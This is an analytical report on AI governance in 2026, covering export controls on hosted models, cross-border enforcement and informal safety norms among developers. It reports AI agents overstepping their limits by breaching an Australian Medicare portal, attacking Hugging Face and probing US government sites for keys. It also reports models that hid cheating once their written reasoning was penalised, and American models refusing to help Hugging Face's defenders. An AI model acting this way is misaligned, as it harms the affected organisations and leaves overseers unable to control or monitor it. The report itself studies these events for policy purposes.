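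The Australian government did not detect the breach itself and learned of it from OpenAI, the company it might want to prosecute. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but told the government only on 10 September. It emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. It took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

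Australia's laws against breaking into computers probably apply here, because they cover acts abroad that have results in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime, and that the government may refer the matter to the police. Intent would be difficult to prove, because the basic offence requires a person to mean to gain access and know that they have no permission, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". Prosecutors would have to show that the company itself was at fault, for instance because it tolerated careless testing.

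If they succeeded, a fine would probably not be difficult to collect. OpenAI has good reason to pay, since it has many Australian customers and announced in 2025 that it would open an office in Sydney. It has also been cooperative so far. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in October. Australia could also stop buying OpenAI's products or make market access depend on new safety duties. The government plans an AI safety law for 2027, and a deadline for reporting incidents would address the delay that angered the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, but not breaches that the developer fails to notice.

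### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has less to lose from US action. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of secretly "distilling" Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. Developers do this routinely with their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale. A Moonshot executive had denied such accusations the day before. ComplexDiscovery cites a CNN report in which several researchers doubted that there was enough time between Fable 5's release and K3's completion for copying on that scale.

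Americans hold most of the evidence that could settle the matter, such as access logs and payment records. Punishing Moonshot is harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft. Both were still threats at the end of July.

The Entity List is a trade blacklist, and suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology under US export control. Listing would have a limited effect on Moonshot, because the best American chips already need a licence for China. Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with Moonshot, and banks elsewhere tend to avoid sanctioned companies for fear of losing their access to dollars. Sanctions could also reduce Moonshot's income from K3, since the model's licence requires companies with high revenue from selling access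 to it to sign a separate agreement. But anyone who had already downloaded K3 would still have it.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would hurt some Americans. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump in July to ask him not to impose one, because it would make AI more expensive for small companies. They have an obvious interest in cheap models, but an example from Hugging Face is harder to dismiss. While Hugging Face was containing the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used a Chinese open model because the leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data.

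### China and the sale of Manus

China went beyond threats when Meta tried to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta signed the deal in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry reviewed the purchase, the country's main planning agency led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the deal. China intervened even though, on paper, an American company was buying a Singaporean one.

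China's leverage probably came from Manus's founders and Meta's Chinese revenue rather than from the location of Manus's head office. The founders are Chinese citizens who built the technology in China. Meta does not run its social networks there, but it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese businesses that advertise to customers abroad. Defying the order could have put that income at risk, though neither Meta nor Beijing has said that this decided the matter.

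In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules that would make such cases easier to win. Under the draft, a company would need an export licence before transferring control of certain AI technology to a foreign owner, and ChinaTalk concludes that moving the company's legal home abroad would no longer help. Companies must already register such transfers while the government considers the draft. Founders who expect to sell to an American buyer now have a reason to start their companies outside China, which would be a loss for China, but it is too early to know how many will.

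### Retaliation

Enforcing the law against a foreign company can also provoke its government. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Next Web reports that he also threatened substantial tariffs.

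The US has carried out such threats before. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and later that month the US State Department barred a former EU commissioner and four European campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Earlier that year Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. He also raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing Brazil's treatment of American social media companies and its prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil did not give in, and by November the US had exempted Brazilian beef and coffee.

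None of these disputes was about AI safety, and American officials might object less to a fine after a serious accident than to a tax. Still, the prospect of American objections seems to influence decisions in Brussels. The EU official who spoke to The New Indian Express admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Australia also depends on that technology and has a much smaller market to bargain with. Its ban on social media for children under 16 has already drawn complaints from Washington.

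## Whether using a model from abroad counts as an export

A government has far more power over a developer at home than over one abroad, and it can use that power to decide what foreigners receive. Export controls are the usual tool. Legislators designed them for things that cross a border, but people in another country can get the use of an AI model in three ways:

1. The developer sends them the weights.
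2. The developer installs the model on servers abroad, either its own or a customer's.
3. The developer keeps the weights at home and answers prompts that arrive over the internet.

The weights leave the country in the first two cases, but only the answers do in the third. Most people abroad use the strongest American models in this third way. In June 2026 the US government treated answering prompts as an export. Four months later the Chinese government proposed rules that would not count this as an export.

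### Exports, deemed exports and releases

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. In the ordinary sense, an export means sending or taking an item out of the country. An item can be a chip, a program or technical information, so emailing controlled blueprints to Toronto is an export, just as mailing them is.

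A "deemed export" can happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in San Jose shows the blueprints to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Broadly, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes some limits that BIS set in 2016. A brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology.

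Handing over a model's weights probably is a release, since the weights and the architecture together are the whole model, but a release does not always need a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and most items that are not on it can go to most countries without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry for the weights of very large models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, so officials had no working entry to apply when they became alarmed about a particular model in June 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, when it issued its controls on remote access to chips.

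### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a smaller group. An Amazon researcher found an apparent way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

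On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model.

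BIS can tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" requirement, and BIS can impose one without public consultation. The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the regulations restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes, for users from a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela.
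- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The first is a poor fit, because the order also applied to Canadians and Germans, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The second suits a new AI model better, but it allows controls only on exports and similar transfers, so it doesn't settle whether using the model counts as such a transfer.

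Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. It could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). An internet address can suggest a user's location but not their nationality. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, such as a coding tool or a sales platform, and Anthropic may know only the company. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a foreign employee could cause a deemed export just by using software that passed requests on to Fable. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

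The shutdown went further than the order, and Reddie notes that it may also have served a political purpose. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Anthropic was already suing the administration over a separate move to put it on a supply-chain blacklist. But the company publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

It is still unclear what the government was worried about. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other deployed models could do the same things. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

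Hoefer distinguishes two ways a government can decide which models to control. It can control only models that give an adversary something it cannot already get elsewhere, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability. The second approach covers far more models, since nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive. It is also easier to administer, and it avoids waiting for proof until it is too late. The administration had not published either kind of standard, so other developers could not tell from the Anthropic case whether their own models might be controlled.

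The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Semafor reported that Lutnick had lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", major US companies and government agencies named in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the department had also reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the withdrawal of the controls on 6 July. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for less than three weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration had by then extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

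### The lawsuit and the meaning of "release"

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers include Canadians who work from Canada and had relied on Fable 5. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argues that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction against enforcement. Anthropic is not a party.

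There appears to have been no ruling since, and there may never be one, because American courts usually drop a case once the government withdraws the measure in dispute. They make an exception if the government could easily do the same again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, seems to have had that possibility in mind when he asked, in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, what would stop the government from doing this to a company like OpenAI. Legion also has to show that officials acted outside the export control statute or the Constitution, because Congress exempted most decisions under the statute from ordinary judicial review.

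The case against the order is that using a hosted model means using a service. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and renting a server does not give a person the technology inside it. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling a prompt and its answer a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch". If there was no release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals inside the United States.

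Legion's developers are in Canada, so the issue for them is less a deemed export than whether Anthropic sends the model out of the country when it answers a prompt from Toronto. That also looks doubtful, because the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation. Someone who can ask a model enough questions can copy much of what it does without seeing its weights, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation in July, and Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have done it. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American developers, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity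 advisory* (2026). China's commerce ministry had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

Harvard Law Review argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the chance of distillation should not make a model's answer a release. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which humans can hardly read. Skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so this possibility does not make object code a release.

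The comparison seems sound, but it only helps people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. A stronger objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of prompts. The risk of distillation might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of them, but it does little to justify requiring one for a Canadian engineer who wants help with a bug.

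The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could also argue that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to make an item on the control list. Anthropic clearly releases its answers to users, so this argument avoids the difficulty about release. But Commerce put its licence requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and did not name any controlled item they would help someone build.

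Sanctions law might have been a better basis in one respect, because US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. However, Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable and its answers are such materials. Anthropic might also have invoked the export regulations' exclusion for published technology. On balance, the critics have the stronger legal argument, at least until Congress or BIS writes a rule that mentions access to models. Nobody has tested that argument in court, though, and Anthropic obeyed the order within hours.

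### The reaction abroad

On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Z.ai advertised "borderless" access to a model that companies could run on their own hardware. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

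Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. The order clearly gave Z.ai and Sakana something to advertise, but it is hard to believe that it prompted the models themselves, because nobody can train a competitive model that quickly. The two writers also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose there from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June, so the figures show that customers had alternatives, but not that the order made them switch.

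The evidence is weaker for the claim that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American AI companies out of their employers' models. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

The loss of trust could still matter more than the lost weeks. A hospital or ministry that builds its systems on an American model now has to consider that it could lose access in an afternoon because of a letter it will never see. Downloaded weights don't carry that risk, and if enough foreign customers switch to them, the US government will lose some of the control it exercised in June.

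### China's draft of 16 October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In October, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that would be banned and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The six include tools that use AI to write and disguise malicious code, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

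One of the licensing entries covers the core technology of large models. This means the weights, the source code, the design of the architecture and methods for training and running the model efficiently. It also includes key checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training. A model only has to meet one of three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
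2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export, whether in overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that threshold. The parameter threshold already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

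Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps the FLOP count low. Kimi K3 would pass the EU's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, but it would need about 160 trillion to reach 10^26 FLOP. A law that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore not cover one of the strongest Chinese models.

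Developers could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping their models just under 2 trillion. But *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so many companies may not want to stay below the threshold. The top-ten condition would still cover some smaller models, and it is very broad because the ministries named no ranking body and the published rankings often disagree. A cheap and popular model could qualify just by being widely used.

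The commerce ministry also explained that offering a model abroad counts as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Deploying a restricted model abroad is an export, though the developer may qualify for an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud servers there. Access through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends prompts) is not an export. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, although this is harder to reconcile with its test because the device then holds at least some of the weights.

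| Act | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights abroad | An export, but usually without a licence unless BIS requires one | An export that needs a licence if the model meets one of the three conditions |
| Installing a model on servers abroad | An export, for the same reason | An export, with an automatic licence possible on the developer's own servers |
| Answering a foreign user's prompt | Disputed, but treated as an export in June 2026 | Not an export |

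Chinese officials had considered going further. In July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Leaving access out of the draft lets these companies keep selling it to foreigners. The government probably gives up little control, because the weights stay with a Chinese company that officials could order to stop selling access.

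The proposed controls would also be easier on open-weight models. They exclude technology already in the public domain, so Kimi K3's published weights would not need a licence. New open-source releases could get an automatic licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the state news agency's account, reports that developers could basically export as soon as they had filed. The ministry would still learn about a release before it happened, which is the only time it can be stopped. ChinaTalk points out that developers now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

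### Registration and what followed the consultation

The proposed bans and licences were not yet in force, but a duty to register took effect on 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let it come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Exporters must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, and must judge for themselves whether the technology is on the list. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

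ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract. This may be meant for open-source releases, since a developer who publishes weights signs no contract with the people who download them.

Registration does not seem to have delayed the large developers. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in reporting a smooth start, and two prominent companies may have had more help than a small one would get.

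The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported that the list of technologies and the range of activities that exporters must register were both unsettled. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since, so registration remains the only binding part of the plan.

### How precisely a government can control access

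The June order was effective in that the US government, with a single letter, cut off a hosted model for every user in the world within a day. It did not have to find the users or ask a foreign court for help, because one American company controlled the servers. China could presumably do the same with a model hosted by a Chinese developer.

A developer would find it hard to cut off only the people a government is worried about. Location would be easier to check than nationality. The experts in the Yahoo case expected internet addresses to identify most French visitors, and a developer today could probably do better. But a block based on location misses anyone who disguises their connection, as a hostile intelligence service would, and it shuts out harmless users in the same country.

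A list of approved customers, like the one in the annex for Mythos 5, is much more reliable, but it excludes nearly everyone, including most Americans. That may be acceptable for a specialised tool for finding security flaws, but it would ruin the business of a company that sells a general assistant to the public.

Developers could verify the identity of every user, as banks do, but they would then have to store passport details for millions of people, and companies that build on their models would have to check their own customers too. A foreign group could still pay someone with the right passport to open an account. These checks would probably work best for customers who send enough prompts to distil a model, since there are far fewer of them and their traffic is easier to notice.

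## Informal safety norms among AI developers

Before any law required it, AI developers had begun to hold back some models, let outsiders test them and publish what they found. They did so largely because others in the field expected it. If a practice rests only on expectations, a developer can drop it without breaking any law.

Because no government enforces an informal norm, other people have to enforce it, and they lose something by doing so, as Posner and Rasmusen (1999) point out in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*. An engineer who resigns over a rushed release punishes her employer but also gives up her salary.

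Norms are easy to confuse with company policies, public pledges and technical standards. A company policy is a document that one company writes and can rewrite. A public pledge is a promise to outsiders, such as the safety commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. A technical standard specifies how to do something, as Content Credentials does for recording where a picture came from. These often overlap with norms and with one another. For example, the expectation among developers that each will publish a safety framework is a norm, but each framework is a company policy and may contain pledges.

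### How norms regulate

The best-known study of norms is about stray cattle. In the early 1980s, the law professor Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners in Shasta County, in rural northern California, and he later expanded the work into a book, *Order without Law*. A rancher had to pay for damage his cattle did in the county's "closed range", even if he had been careful, but he usually owed nothing for damage in its "open range".

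Ellickson asked 25 landowners which kind of range they lived in, and 21 knew, but it made little difference to how they behaved. Nearly all ranchers thought that an owner should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass, whatever the law. When an animal strayed, the neighbour would phone, and the rancher would apologise and fetch it. People kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. This worked because they also dealt with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years.

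The economist David Friedman's review of the book in *Reason*, "The Irrelevance of Law", describes how neighbours punished a rancher who kept offending. They spread the word about him and might drive his cattle somewhere inconvenient, but they almost never went to court. Friedman also suggests that norms have limits. Nineteenth-century whalers had a norm for deciding who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in, because any two captains gained from agreeing on one. They had no norm capping the total catch, since a cap helps only if everyone observes it, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

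Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, treats norms as one of four forces that constrain behaviour, along with law, markets and architecture, meaning the way things are built. To reduce thefts of car radios, a government could threaten thieves with longer sentences, or manufacturers could build radios that work in only one car. Law can also act through the other three forces, for example by taxing cigarettes or requiring ramps in buildings. A hosted model's architecture includes the provider's control over the servers. Publishing the weights removes that constraint, so limiting how people use the model depends more on law and norms.

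### The main norms

Staged release means giving a model to a few people first, or publishing a weaker version, and widening access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI made the practice famous with GPT-2, a text generator that it thought people might use for spam and fake news. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the largest, which it released that November after two intermediate steps, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students had already published their own copy of the largest version in August, so OpenAI's restraint delayed access by at most six months. Developers still follow the norm mainly for hosted models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, where the provider can withdraw access after release.

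Published safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

Outside testers are meant to catch problems that a developer has missed or would rather not find. The developer gives a research group or government institute early access to a model, and the testers try to make it do something dangerous. But the developer decides how much access they get and for how long. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers had only days to test, compared with months previously.

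The norm of disclosing incidents depends even more on the company's goodwill, as the Medicare case showed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

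A more technical norm, which many safety researchers favour, is that developers should not score a model during training on the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Many models write out such reasoning, and developers search it for signs of cheating. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing suspicious reasoning, it went on cheating at programming tasks but stopped mentioning it. A developer that ignores the norm therefore damages its own means of catching a misbehaving model, so it has a selfish reason to comply. Posner and Rasmusen would call this an automatic sanction, like crashing because you drove on the wrong side of the road.

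Staff enforce several of these norms through letters and resignations, and their pressure is powerful because skilled researchers are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a military contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In 2024 OpenAI stopped enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, after one of them refused to sign and the terms became public. Staff pressure promotes safety only when staff want it to, and when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they wanted the return of Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed, rather than more caution.

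### Open-model communities

Ela argues in *Law and Norms in Collective Action*, in the context of carbon emissions, that norms can shape behaviour even in loose-knit groups. People who share models on sites such as Hugging Face mostly don't know each other, but they do enforce some norms, especially about honesty and credit. In 2024 two Stanford students apologised and withdrew a model after users showed that it copied one from a Chinese team. The same year, an American entrepreneur lost much of his credibility within days when testers could not reproduce the scores he claimed for his model Reflection 70B.

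Safety norms are weaker and more contested in these communities. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a model on posts from a notoriously racist message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning him, and Hugging Face blocked further downloads, though some people already had copies. But many Hugging Face users deliberately remove the safety training from models, then publish them and advertise them as "uncensored". These users consider a model defective if it refuses requests. The most widely shared norm is openness, which conflicts with staged release.

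### Chinese laboratories

Leading Chinese developers commonly publish their models' weights, often with a detailed technical report, but say less about safety. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February, but it missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that covered safety teams and testing for dangerous behaviour. The industry alliance behind these commitments has close ties to the government, so the commitments are not purely informal.

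In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety. It cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies already face binding rules. A company that publishes little can therefore score low even if it tests its models extensively. Scientific norms can also prompt companies to disclose more. DeepSeek added details on safety to its September 2025 *Nature* article about its R1 model after peer reviewers asked for them.

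### Pledges compared with conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of pledges and conduct. The 2023 pledge to the White House had eight parts, including testing models, protecting weights and reporting what a model can do. Apple joined the original 15 companies in 2024. The researchers split the pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

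| Company or group | Share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The lower figure must be right, because the average cannot exceed 21% if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a US institute access to their models. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates what companies did, because those that make no pictures or sound met most of the requirement automatically.

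The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company can score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Withholding details about how model weights are protected is partly defensible, since a detailed account could help someone steal them. The study also gave credit for modest steps, which raises scores. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because a company may have promised only what it already did.

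### Anthropic's pause pledge

Promises to stop development are especially hard to keep. In its original framework, Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if a model became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

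Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The pledge was weaker than many people had believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, extended this exception to cases where any rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It turned its stronger future security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into recommendations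 for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Still, they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that going back on its promises hurts a company even if it has good reasons. Both points seem right. Anthropic had allowed people to believe that the pledge was firm, and those people now have less reason to trust the next one. Anthropic's website also lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

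### The pauses of 2026

Within months OpenAI did roughly what Anthropic had called unrealistic. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

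Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these measures significantly delayed research, and that a new monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after its disclosure about government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of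 GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

No American law required the pauses, and President Trump said that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The pauses are therefore evidence against the view that developers always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence of a norm, because OpenAI also had to consider lawmakers, possible prosecution and angry victims.

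Friedman's whaling example helps explain how a company that in February dropped a pledge to pause could still pause in August. A developer that pauses to secure its own test environment benefits even if its rivals do nothing, because it avoids the next break-in. Most of the 2026 pauses were of this kind. A developer that pauses because frontier AI in general has become too dangerous gains little unless the others pause too. Pausing to fix one's own security can probably survive as a norm, but nothing in 2026 shows that pausing over the general danger can.

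### What sustains a norm and what breaks it

Frontier developers, like Ellickson's ranchers, are few and deal with one another repeatedly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Staff also move between developers and take expectations and inside knowledge with them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. This fits the idea that close-knit groups keep norms better. But the six include the main frontier developers, whose business the pledge suited best, so membership may explain little of the gap.

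Newcomers have fewer of these ties, though criticism can still affect them. When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this reckless. xAI published a report the following month. The breach was easy to see because people expected a safety report with the release. Outsiders could not have noticed as quickly if xAI had trained Grok on its written reasoning.

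When one company breaks a safety norm, its competitors can use that as an excuse to do the same. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's old one, allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Such clauses can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, but secrecy makes improvements less likely because companies can't match safeguards they don't know about.

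### What a regulator can see

A regulator who relies on public information sees the documents and announcements that norms produce much better than the conduct behind them.

| Norm | What is public | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Dates and terms of access | Use inside the company before release |
| Safety frameworks | The text and its revisions | Whether managers follow it |
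| Outside testing | Reports that the company lets testers publish | Time, access and withheld findings |
| Incident disclosure | Incidents that a company or victim reports | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |
| Reasoning kept out of training | The developer's own statement | How the developer scored the model |
| Pauses | The announcement | Which work actually stopped |
| Staff pressure | Open letters and resignations | Complaints that managers settle or ignore |

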